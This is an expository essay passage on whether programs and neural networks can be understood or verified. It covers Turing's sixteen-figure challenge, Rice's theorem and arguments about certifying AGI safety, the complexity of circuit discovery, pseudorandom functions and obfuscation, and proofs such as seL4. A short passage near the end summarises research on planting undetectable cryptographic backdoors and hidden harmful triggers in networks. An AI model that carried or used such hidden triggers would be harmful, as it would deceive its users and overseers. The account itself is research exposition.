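The trouble is the size of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. A computer that steps through a billion states a second would need about 585 years for 64 bits. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if each of the 1,000 storage units in Turing's sixteen-figure program had held a single bit, there would have been about 10<sup>301</sup> states. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita,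 2026) gives chess as an example. The game is finite, with about 10<sup>44</sup> positions, and working backwards from the final positions would in principle yield a correct move for each one, but nobody can carry this out.

A large number of states rules out only checking them one by one. For example, a program that stores a number in 8,192 bits, subtracts 1 repeatedly and stops at 0 has about 10<sup>2466</sup> states, but it is easy to see that it always stops.

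*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) analyses a less trivial case, a trained program that recognises digits from sixteen blocks of an image. Each block has four possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Simas asked how many blocks the program needs to keep all its decisions the same. Eleven were enough on 510 test images, but fifteen are needed over all possible inputs. Simas could establish the larger figure without checking every input because the program is a decision tree. It sorts the inputs into regions with one answer each, so comparing the regions is enough. Simas also proves that checking whether a program can do without one part of its input can be very hard when the program is given as an arbitrary compact circuit of logical operations.

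### An argument that nobody can verify advanced AI

Gumbau Mezquita uses these theorems to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of an artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system that can compute anything computable and can modify itself without limit. He treats safety as a property of what the system computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe.

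This step is valid, and it matters wherever the program to be checked could be anything. If an AI system writes code and a filter decides which code may run, the filter will inevitably block some safe programs, allow some unsafe ones, or sometimes fail to produce a result.

A developer who wants to verify one system, however, does not need an algorithm that works for every program. Melo and colleagues had proposed restricting AI to finite machines that always halt. In reply, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that a system which modifies itself needs a guarantee covering all finite configurations. He appeals to Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. But some statements can be proved true in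 all of them, such as "everything is identical to itself", and a useful safety claim might be provable too.

He overreaches most clearly on self-modification. He proves that, for certain modification rules and safety properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a revision leaves its safety status unchanged. From this he concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

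A small counterexample shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input and its answer to the input 0 is at most 5. Each revision doubles the answer to 0 and adds 1 to every other answer. This rule satisfies the conditions of his theorem. A program that never answers stays unsafe, and some safe programs become unsafe. For example, a program that answers 4 to everything will answer 8 to the input 0 after one revision. But if the first program answers 0 to everything, every later version is safe because twice 0 is 0, even though its other answers grow by 1 at every revision.

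Although no method works for every system, one may still work for a particular system. Engineers can design a system so that a proof is available, or allow only revisions that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita describes such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. That seems fair, and the sacrifices may be large, but they still make verification possible.

### Which questions about neural networks are hard

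Rice's theorem does not apply to a network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers. If each unit replaces negative sums with zero, then for any input it either passes its sum on or outputs zero. With *n* units there are at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of these two states, and within each combination the output is a linear formula in the input. Many questions about the network are therefore decidable, and the main concern is the time needed to answer them.

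Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every other problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the hardness results for neural networks depend on this conjecture or similar ones.

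Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of program that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. One kind was the multilayer perceptron, a plain layered network with units of the type just described. The others were the perceptron, which simply compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and a type of decision diagram that includes decision trees. Barceló and colleagues obtained these results:

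| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs alter this output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs, held fixed, guarantee the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer inputs, held fixed, guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
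| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of setting the rest give "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In coNP problems, "no" answers have short proofs. Here, such a proof is a single setting of the other inputs that changes the output. Theorists believe Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete problems are harder still and would stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. The class #P covers problems of counting solutions.

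The problem is hard because a network can compute any formula of elementary logic. A unit can compute "and" by adding two inputs, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with zero, so that it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Subtracting an input from 1 gives "not", and these two operations are enough to build any formula. Deciding whether any input changes the network's output from "no" to "yes" therefore means deciding whether the formula can ever be true, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

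How hard it is to explain a program's answer also depends on which inputs the explanation must cover. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) consider a decision tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. A computer can quickly find a set of pixels that guarantees the tree's answer, with no unnecessary pixels. If the guarantee has to hold only for realistic images, a second program must recognise those images, and it may be much more complicated than the tree. The task then becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

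These questions are about how outputs depend on inputs. Researchers who study the inside of a network often look for a circuit, a part of the network proposed as the mechanism behind one of its abilities. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard it is to find one in a multilayer perceptron. One of their problems is to find, given a network, an input and a number *u*, a circuit of at most *u* neurons that reproduces the network's output on that input by itself.

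Many variants of this problem are NP-hard, even for shallow networks, and approximation doesn't generally make them tractable. Adolfi and colleagues considered methods that come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, methods that come within a fixed proportion of it, and several kinds of method that succeed only with high probability or on most inputs. They found hard problems that none of these methods can solve efficiently.

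It is tractable, however, to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output and is only guaranteed to contain at least one neuron it needs. The whole network reproduces its own output and the empty circuit does not, so if one removes neurons one at a time in a fixed order, there must be a point where the circuit still works but would fail if it lost the next neuron. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain any number of neurons it does not need.

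Approximation helps with some explanations in terms of inputs but not others. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) considers small sets of input features that determine a model's output with at least a chosen probability. If the set has to work on average over a fixed dataset, a polynomial-time method can find one within a constant factor of the smallest, even for neural networks. If the set has to explain a single prediction, no polynomial-time method can guarantee one within any bounded factor of the smallest. The first problem is easier because averaging over the dataset gives it a regularity that individual predictions lack.

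### Circuits with guarantees

Trying every possible circuit soon becomes impractical, since a network of 31 neurons already has about two billion subsets. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search for circuits in tiny networks trained to compute logical operations. Even in these networks there were too many combinations to try, so the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the components.

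Better methods can now prove properties of the circuits they find, at least in small networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, started with a whole network and tried to remove its components one at a time. They removed a component only if a verification program first proved that the remaining circuit's output would stay within a set distance of the full network's, both for three test images and for every possible image close to them. For comparison, they repeated the procedure but checked only the three images.

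The quick version took less than a second per circuit, but when the verifier checked all the nearby images, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits passed, depending on the network. The version with proofs took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, and all its circuits passed. Its circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons in the digit-recognition network, for example, compared with about 13 for the quick version.

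That network had 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters, and Kimi K3 has roughly 270 million times as many parameters. In the other three networks, the components to be removed were filters (groups of units that detect one pattern across an image), and there were 8, 48 and 72 of them. The region covered by each proof was also small. When Hadad and colleagues made it five times as wide for the digit network, the average circuit grew to almost 29 of the 31 neurons, so it was barely simpler than the whole network. The verifier searched for up to 45 seconds per query and returned "unknown" if it ran out of time, so, like the interval analyser, it is sound but incomplete.

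A circuit may be far from the smallest that works even when no single component can be removed without breaking it. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components, in which the circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of the components output 1. One component copies the input *b*, which is also the correct output, and the other two both copy the input *a*. The two copies of *a* cancel, so removing both leaves the circuit working, but removing only one breaks it. A search that tests only single removals would therefore keep all three components when one is enough.

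*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reached larger networks, including the language model GPT-2 Small, by proving a different property. Circuit-finding methods start from a set of examples, and changing a few of them can change the circuit. The paper proves that the components it certifies are stable under such changes. It runs an existing method many times, dropping examples at random each time, and keeps a component only if nearly all the runs select it. It abstains where the runs disagree too much.

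Suppose that each run drops each example with probability 0.9 and that more than 95 per cent of runs select a certain component. If someone alters five examples, the chance that a run drops all five, and so is unaffected, is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent. The change can affect at most 41 per cent of runs, so more than half will still select the component. Because a computer can only sample the possible runs, the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence. It covers only the choice of components under small changes to the examples, so a perfectly stable circuit could still fail to match the network on an untested input.

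### Hard cases and actual networks

The hardness theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network of a given kind, but they do not show that the networks people have trained are hard to analyse. The proofs rely on networks built to encode difficult problems. Training might produce networks like that, though the theorems give no reason to think so.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst cases are worth studying because so little is known about the problem. They also think experiments suggest that real networks are no easier, since existing methods often find circuits that disagree with one another or fail to reproduce the network's behaviour. This is weak evidence, because a poor method can give bad results on an easy network. NP-completeness is also often a poor guide to how hard a problem is in practice. Hadad and colleagues must solve an NP-complete problem to find the smallest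 circuits, and they note that modern solvers often do this efficiently.

Successes with real networks don't prove that networks are easy to analyse either, because researchers deliberately chose simple tasks to study, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes. Showing that a program like Turing's would defeat an investigator requires a way to produce programs that are hard to analyse in nearly every case, not only in the worst case. Cryptographers try to build such methods.

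## Finding a program from its replies

Turing gave his sixteen-figure program as an example of a machine whose laws could not be discovered by observation, but he did not prove this. Mathematicians have since learned a good deal about what an investigator can discover from a program's replies alone. Most of their results support Turing, though they rely on an unproved assumption.

### The arithmetic of the challenge

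Turing allowed the investigator a thousand years. At two seconds a reply, that is enough time for about 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> replies, but there are 10<sup>16</sup> possible inputs. If she only recorded replies, she would cover about one input in 630,000, and completing the list would take about 630 million years. To predict the reply to an untried input, she has to find a rule.

The number of possible rules depends on what Turing meant by 1,000 units of storage. In his 1950 paper, he measures a machine's storage by the logarithm to base 2 of its number of states, so a unit is a binary digit. The hardware is consistent with this. *Alan Turing's Manual for the Ferranti Mk. I*, which Robert Thau transcribed in 2000, has an appendix on the earlier Manchester machine that Turing was using at the time. Its electronic store had four tubes, each holding 32 lines of 40 binary digits, and an instruction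 took up 20 digits. A program of 1,000 binary digits would therefore have had at most 50 instructions and fitted on one tube. If a unit were a whole line, the program would have been nearly eight times the size of the electronic store, and Turing would hardly have called it small. He also wrote in the 1950 paper that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so the program may have taken him a day to write.

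There are at most 2<sup>1000</sup> programs of this size, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. A reply of sixteen decimal figures carries up to 53 bits of information, and 1,000 divided by 53 is a little under 19. So 19 replies, which the machine could give in 38 seconds, might be enough to identify the program. If every wrong program replied at random, about 10<sup>13</sup> of them would match the first 18 replies by chance, but the probability that any of them matched all 19 would be about one in a thousand.

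"Sixteen-figure" may have meant 16 teleprinter characters rather than 16 decimal digits. Turing used 16 of these characters to write the 80 binary digits held in the machine's arithmetic register. If that is what he meant, 13 replies might be enough.

Real programs do not reply at random, and two of them may differ only on an input that the investigator never tries. This hardly matters if she only wants to predict a program's replies. Suppose she tries inputs at random and looks for any program of 1,000 digits that fits all the replies. A program that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs has less than a 99 per cent chance of passing each test. After 70,000 tests, the chance that any such program, out of 2<sup>1000</sup> candidates, has passed them all is below one in a thousand. The machine could supply those replies in 39 hours, and any program that fitted them would almost certainly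 be right on at least 99 per cent of inputs.

So the investigator has plenty of data, but finding a program that fits it is difficult. A computer that checked a billion billion programs a second would need more than 10<sup>275</sup> years to try every candidate program.

Checking one guess is easy, however. Most instructions took 1.8 milliseconds, so a program that replies within two seconds can carry out at most about 1,100. She can reject any guess that runs longer, so the halting problem never arises. The search is therefore in NP, and a polynomial-time method for the NP-complete problems would also find programs of this kind from their replies. Nobody can yet prove Turing's claim for such programs in general, because a proof would show that no such method exists.

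### When the states can be counted

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine in a sealed box by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a longer experiment. The cash machine that counts wrong PINs is a simple example. However many wrong PINs the experimenter enters, the machine may be counting to a higher number.

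She can, however, identify the machine if she knows an upper limit on the number of states and can return the machine to its start. Any two machines that behave differently and have at most *n* states each will give different replies to some sequence of fewer than 2*n* inputs, so she can try every such sequence. But with two possible inputs at each step, even a limit of 30 states gives about 10<sup>18</sup> sequences.

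In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Dana Angluin gave a far quicker method for an investigator who can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the investigator runs the machine from its starting state on a sequence of their choice and sees the output. In an equivalence query, they propose a complete machine to a teacher, who either accepts it or gives them a sequence on which it produces the wrong output.

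Turing's 1950 paper happens to describe a suitable machine. A wheel turns through 120 degrees every second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. The investigator can work the lever but sees only the lamp. Let T stand for a second in which the wheel turns and H for a second in which the lever holds it, and suppose that the wheel starts two turns away from the lit position. Angluin's algorithm, in the form given in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, then goes as follows:

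1. The investigator knows of one state, the start, and has one test, which is to look at the lamp. It is dark at the start, after T and after H. Nothing distinguishes these, so she proposes a machine with a single state and a lamp that never lights.
2. The teacher rejects it and gives the counterexample TT, after which the lamp is lit.
3. Her proposed machine was in the same state after T as at the start. But a further T lights the lamp in one case and not in the other, so T must lead to a second state. "Turn once more, then look" becomes a second test.
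4. She applies both tests after each known state has received one more input. After TT, the lamp is lit and then goes dark, which matches neither known state. She has found a third.
5. She does the same for the third state. H never changes the results, and TTT gives the same results as the start. Every input now leads to a known state, so she proposes the three-state machine in the table, and the teacher accepts it.

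| Sequence so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more turn | Next state after T | Next state after H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | dark | dark | T | none |
| T | dark | lit | TT | T |
| TT | lit | dark | none | TT |

She needed ten runs and one counterexample. She never saw the wheel, and to her a state is a pattern of future replies. For a machine with *m* states and two inputs, the tests take at most 3*m*<sup>2</sup> runs, plus a few more for each counterexample. For thirty states, that is about 2,700 runs rather than 10<sup>18</sup>. Fisman reports in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that engineers use the algorithm to design and verify systems, although large systems remain a challenge.

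The investigator relies heavily on the teacher. For example, a lock might open for only one sixteen-digit number and stop working, without any sign, at the first wrong digit. It has only 18 states, one for each number of correct digits from 0 to 16 and one for having stopped working. The investigator learns the code from a teacher's counterexample, but may have to try 10<sup>16</sup> numbers if there is no teacher. Random tests can replace the teacher if the investigator accepts being right on nearly all inputs, but she would then conclude that the lock never opens.

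Even a teacher would help little with Turing's program, because the program may have far too many states. After the machine reads a number, its state must determine the reply, so if every input gets a different reply, the machine needs at least 10<sup>16</sup> possible states at that point. A method that examines states one by one would then take longer than trying every input. Angluin's algorithm is efficient for machines with few enough states to list, but a program of fifty instructions can have too many.

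### Functions that look random

A short program with many states can still be easy to predict. Suppose Turing's program multiplied its input by a secret number, added another secret number and kept the last sixteen digits. An investigator who suspected this could find both numbers by asking for the replies to 0 and 1. The reply to 0 is the number added, and subtracting it from the reply to 1 gives the multiplier.

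Turing knew from his wartime codebreaking how much depends on such a suspicion. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, he writes that probability theory is most effective when the codebreaker already understands the type of cipher and only has to find the keys, and less valuable for working out the type. The type of program he used for the challenge is unknown. The appendix to his manual covers only the routines that people used often, probably less than a quarter of those written, and the sixteen-figure program is not among them.

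Modern cryptographers assume that the investigator knows the type, and they rely on the key alone to defeat her. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali made this aim precise by defining a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions, one for each key. Anyone with the key can compute replies quickly. An investigator without it may choose inputs and see the replies, but she has no feasible way to tell a function with a randomly chosen key from one whose replies are all independently random. The Weizmann Institute's summary of the work describes a black box that stores only *k* secret bits and yet passes for a random function.

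The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random string into one twice as long that no feasible test can tell from random. The constructed program starts with the key and reads the input's binary digits in order. For each digit, it applies the generator to its current string and keeps the left half for a 0 or the right half for a 1. For the input 101, it keeps the right half, then the left, then the right, and the last half kept is the reply. Each input follows its own path down a branching tree. A sixteen-figure decimal number has at most 54 binary digits, so 54 applications of the generator produce any reply, although the tree has about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> ends.

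To see why this works, suppose we replace the generator's output with truly random strings, one level at a time, from the top of the tree to the bottom. Every reply is then random. An investigator who could tell this tree from the original could also detect the replacement at one of the levels. But then she could tell the generator's output from random strings, which by assumption nobody can feasibly do.

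A guess at an untried sixteen-figure reply from a random function is right once in 10<sup>16</sup> times. If an investigator could do noticeably better against a pseudorandom function, she could tell it apart from a random one, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out. Turing's claim therefore holds for any pseudorandom function, provided that the key is random and the investigator is limited to feasible methods.

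It also depends on whether pseudorandom functions exist. Goldreich and colleagues need a one-way function, which is easy to compute but which no feasible method can reverse for more than a tiny share of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. The assumption that one-way functions exist is stronger than the usual one about NP-complete problems, because it requires hardness in nearly every case, not just the worst. Pseudorandom functions may even help explain why such assumptions are so hard to prove. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* lists, among their consequences, barriers to proving that problems need large amounts of computation.

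The theorem concerns keys that can grow without limit, so it does not strictly apply to a program of exactly 1,000 binary digits. For fixed sizes, the evidence is that capable people have tried and failed to break particular ciphers. In 1994 David Wheeler and Roger Needham of Cambridge published the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, which takes a few lines of code and uses a key of 128 bits. Analysts have found flaws in it, but no practical way to predict its replies under a single secret key. By a rough count, one reply takes a thousand simple steps, close to what the Manchester machine could carry out in two seconds. The algorithm may not fit into 50 instructions, but with a little more room someone could repeat Turing's challenge today and expect to win.

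### Learning from examples

In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to show that whole classes of simple programs are hard to learn. One of their arguments uses the RSA cipher, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In a toy version, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. A sender encrypts the message 4 by raising it to the third power, which gives 64, and keeping the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. The holder of the private key decrypts 31 by raising it to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder on division by 33, which is 4.

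Suppose a learner sees many encrypted messages, each labelled to show whether the original was odd or even, and must learn to label new ones. She could have made these examples herself by choosing messages and encrypting them with the public key, so they give her no advantage over a codebreaker. Cryptographers have proved that anyone who can do this labelling noticeably better than chance can recover whole messages. So if RSA is secure, no feasible method can learn to label new messages, even though a short rule, decryption with the private key, labels them perfectly.

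Kearns and Valiant showed that a small logical formula, a small finite-state machine or a neural network with a fixed number of layers can compute this rule if the inputs are suitably prepared. So for each of these classes, no feasible method can learn every program in the class from examples alone, whatever form its answer takes.

Finite-state machines appear here, although Angluin's algorithm can learn them, because this learner must work from the examples it is given, whereas Angluin's investigator chooses the inputs. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov later proved, on similar assumptions, that formulas and shallow networks remain hard to learn even when the learner can try any input.

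### What the code gives away

All these results concern an investigator who can see a program's replies but not its code. Someone who has the program, including its key, can predict any reply by running it, but even then some questions about it cannot feasibly be answered. Suppose a program applies a one-way function to each input and does something harmful if the result equals a number stored in the code. Someone reading the code can see that there is a trigger, explain how it works and check any input she suspects, but she cannot feasibly find the input that activates it.

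Programmers can also try to make the code uninformative, which is called obfuscation. Ideally, someone reading the obfuscated code could work out no more than someone who can only test the program and see its replies. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

In simplified form, their counterexample is a program with two long secret numbers, *a* and *b*, and two modes. In the first mode, it replies *b* to the input *a* and 0 to everything else. In the second, it takes the text of another program, runs that program in its first mode on *a* for a limited time, and replies 1 if the result is *b* and 0 if not. A tester who can only run the program will see nothing but zeros unless she guesses a secret number. If she also has the program's text, however scrambled, she can enter it in the second mode, and the reply will be 1. The reply would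 be 0 if the first mode were a dummy that always replied 0, so the text lets her distinguish two programs that she could not tell apart without it.

This shows that having the code can help, but here it reveals only one fact about a contrived program. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same length compute the same function, no feasible procedure can tell which one an obfuscated text came from. Suppose a programmer writes the leap-year rule once with a long, pointless detour and once in its plain form, padded with blank steps to the same length. A reader given an obfuscated version could run it on 1900 and discover the mistake, but she could not tell whether the programmer had used the plain form or the detour.

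In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this using assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. Earlier proposals had relied on newer assumptions, and attackers had broken several of those proposals. The method is still far from everyday use. In 2025 Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi described the existing schemes as impractical and proposed a simpler construction, *Diamond iO*, but it depends on a new assumption that has had little scrutiny. The obfuscators that software companies use rename variables and tangle the order of the steps, with no comparable proof that a patient reader cannot reverse these changes.

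### Ciphers, networks and brains

Cryptographers design ciphers to resist analysis, but nobody designed the brain or most trained networks to do so. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that we can learn much about either from results about ciphers.

The doubt is well founded for trained networks. Training is a feasible procedure that finds a program from examples, and it would have failed if the behaviour in the examples had been pseudorandom. An investigator who collects a network's replies can usually train a second network to imitate it, at least on similar inputs. Like the woman with two chess computers, she can then predict the first network without knowing how it works.

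Investigators have gone further with small networks and recovered the weights. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov treated the task as a problem in codebreaking. When each unit in a network replaces negative sums with zero, the output follows a straight line as the input changes, until a unit switches on or off and the line bends. They searched for these bends and worked out the weights from them. They copied a digit-recognising network of 100,000 weights almost exactly, using about three million queries and less than an hour. That network takes up thousands of times as much storage as Turing's program. A good cipher has no such bends, because changing one digit of the input changes about half the binary digits of the reply. A program's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find from outside. An investigator who recovers the weights has the same numbers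 as the network's makers, but still no explanation of them.

Someone can also deliberately put a cipher in a network. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how whoever trains a network could add a hidden trigger based on digital signatures. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible testing of the replies would reveal it. So although ordinary networks are easy to copy, we can't assume the same of one from a dishonest supplier.

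The brain is hard to investigate for reasons that have little to do with ciphers. Angluin's investigator resets the machine before every run, but a person can't be reset and remembers the last question. The brain may also store too much to be determined from its replies. Turing gives estimates of its storage from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits and favours the lower end. Turing's program supplied 53 bits every two seconds. If an investigator had to determine every bit in the brain from replies at that rate, it would take at least 12 years for the lowest estimate and more than a million years for the highest.

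A cipher can still serve as Turing's counterexample even though somebody designed it to hide its laws. Turing's 1949 comparison with the brain is a separate claim that needs evidence from the study of brains.

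## Proving that programs do what they should

Four months before the Manchester seminar, Turing had described a way to establish what a program does for every input without trying each one. He presented it in a three-page paper, *Checking a Large Routine*, on 24 June 1949 at a conference in Cambridge for the new EDSAC computer. According to the Turing Archive's catalogue entry for the paper, *AMT/B/8*, the printed version contained several transcription errors, which F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones corrected in 1984.

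Turing began with an ordinary addition, which *Program logics, first lecture* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces. Five four-figure numbers add up to 26,104. Someone who has only the numbers and the total must check the sum all at once, because digits carry from one column to the next. If the person who did the sum also writes down the total of each column, the checker can confirm each one separately, for example that 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29. Turing wanted programmers to help checkers in the same way, by stating what should be true at chosen points in a program.

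### The factorial routine

His example calculates the factorial of *n*, written *n*!, which is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The machine can add but not multiply. Turing drew a flow chart, since no programming notation was widely enough known, but in modern form the routine is:

    u = 1
    r = 1
    while r < n:
        v = u
        s = 1
        repeat:
            u = u + v
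            s = s + 1
        until s > r
        r = r + 1
    output u

The inner loop adds *v* to *u* exactly *r* times, which multiplies *u* by *r* + 1. For *n* = 4, the routine performs six additions:

| r | s | v | u before adding | u after adding | 10(n − r) + (r − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
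| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 10 |

Two invariants explain why this works. Whenever the routine reaches the test "while r < n", *u* equals *r*!. And just before each addition, *v* equals *r*! and *u* equals *s* × *r*!. In the fifth row, for instance, *s* is 2, *r*! is 6 and *u* is 12. A checker can confirm both invariants for every *n* from 1 upwards in five small steps:

1. At the start, *r* and *u* are both 1, and 1! is 1.
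2. On entering the inner loop, the routine copies *u* into *v* and sets *s* to 1, so *v* is *r*! and *u* is 1 × *r*!.
3. One addition turns *s* × *r*! into (*s* + 1) × *r*!. Then *s* goes up by 1, so the second invariant holds again.
4. The inner loop ends when *s* is *r* + 1, so *u* is (*r* + 1) × *r*!, which is (*r* + 1)!. Then *r* goes up by 1, and *u* is *r*! again.
5. The outer loop ends when *r* equals *n*, so the output is *n*!.

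The routine might still run forever. To rule this out, Turing asked the programmer for a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. The last column of the table shows a simple version for *n* = 4. Each addition within the same inner loop lowers the units. When *r* goes up, the tens fall, whatever happens to the units. A whole number that never drops below zero can't keep falling, so the routine must stop. Turing used 2<sup>80</sup> and 2<sup>40</sup> where the table has 10 and 1, to allow for larger numbers. He also added a small term for the position in the flow chart so that the quantity fell at every step. Nobody has found such a quantity for the Collatz loop.

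Turing also mentioned that the answer must be less than 2<sup>40</sup>, but then ignored this condition. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, argues that Turing probably had the Manchester computer in mind, whose words had 40 binary digits. On that machine the routine would work up to 14!, which is about 87 billion, and fail at 15!. The five steps above are correct for whole numbers of any size, but the machine can represent only some of them.

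### Programs with and without their author's help

In June, Turing assumed that the program's author would help the checker. The author writes down that *u* equals *s* × *r*!, and a checker who doesn't know how the routine works can confirm it one piece at a time. In October, Turing described an investigator faced with a program that somebody else had put into a machine.

Wiedijk's reconstruction of the routine for the Manchester computer shows how much the author's statements contribute. It has 25 instructions, each written as four teleprinter characters, and uses seven kinds of operation. Anyone who found those characters without an explanation would have to guess the relation between *u*, *s* and *r* before proving anything. A good guesser might find it after watching *u* go through 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 18 and 24. Guessing is much harder for longer programs, and no procedure can find suitable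 invariants for every program, because the general questions are undecidable. Turing's view in June that programs can be checked is therefore consistent with his view in October that an investigator might be unable to work out a simple one.

His paper had little influence. According to Leroy, Robert Floyd rediscovered the idea in 1967. Floyd attached a proposition to every arrow of a flow chart and gave a rule for each kind of command, which determines what must be true after the command if a given proposition was true before it. In 1969 Tony Hoare replaced the flow charts with program text. In the usual notation today, {P} c {Q} means that if P is true before the command c runs, Q is true when it finishes. For example, if *x* is at most 9 before the command "x = x + 1", it is at most 10 afterwards. Under Hoare's rule for loops, if one pass through the loop preserves P, then P is still true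 when the loop ends, and so is the condition for ending it. The loop in the factorial routine preserves *u* = *r*! and ends when *r* = *n*, so at the end *u* = *n*!.

Floyd saw that a computer could work out most of the propositions if the programmer supplied one for each innermost loop. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre gives the factorial routine to Why3, a modern tool of this kind, with two invariants and two decreasing quantities. Hoare claimed that, in principle, pure deduction from a program's text can reveal everything the program will do. In practice, how far people can do this depends on the program's size, and for forty years they could do it only for small programs.

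### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers left as much as they could out of the kernel. Even the drivers run outside it, as ordinary programs.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel does what its specification requires. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C, and leaves out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. It is 200,000 lines long and was checked by a program called Isabelle. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that it would fill 3,500 printed pages. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof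 took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could use.

The theorem establishes that the C code can do only what the specification allows. The 4,900-line specification describes the effect of each request a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel achieves it. The kernel therefore never crashes, every request finishes, and no malformed request can subvert it. All this assumes that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, work correctly.

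Klein and colleagues used the same ingredients as Turing, on a far larger scale. Proving more than 150 invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in the first and longer of the proof's two stages. Each invariant must remain true whatever the kernel does, so a small change to the code can require a lot of new proof work. One new feature changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year.

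Before the second stage of the proof began, students and other developers using the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, though many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for zero.

By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a further proof that the machine instructions match the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also describes proofs that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may read or change which data. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, expected the last of the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors by the middle of that year, and *seL4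 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that it is finished. seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that the proofs still do not cover start-up or the hardware that controls devices' access to memory.

Linux has about 3,700 times as much code as seL4. With the same effort per line, a proof for it would take about 74,000 person-years. Klein and colleagues thought that the proof for a second kernel would take only 6 person-years instead of 20, and at that rate Linux would take about 22,000. But Linux's developers didn't design it to be easy to verify, and its parts depend on one another, so even the higher figure may be too low.

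### The CompCert compiler

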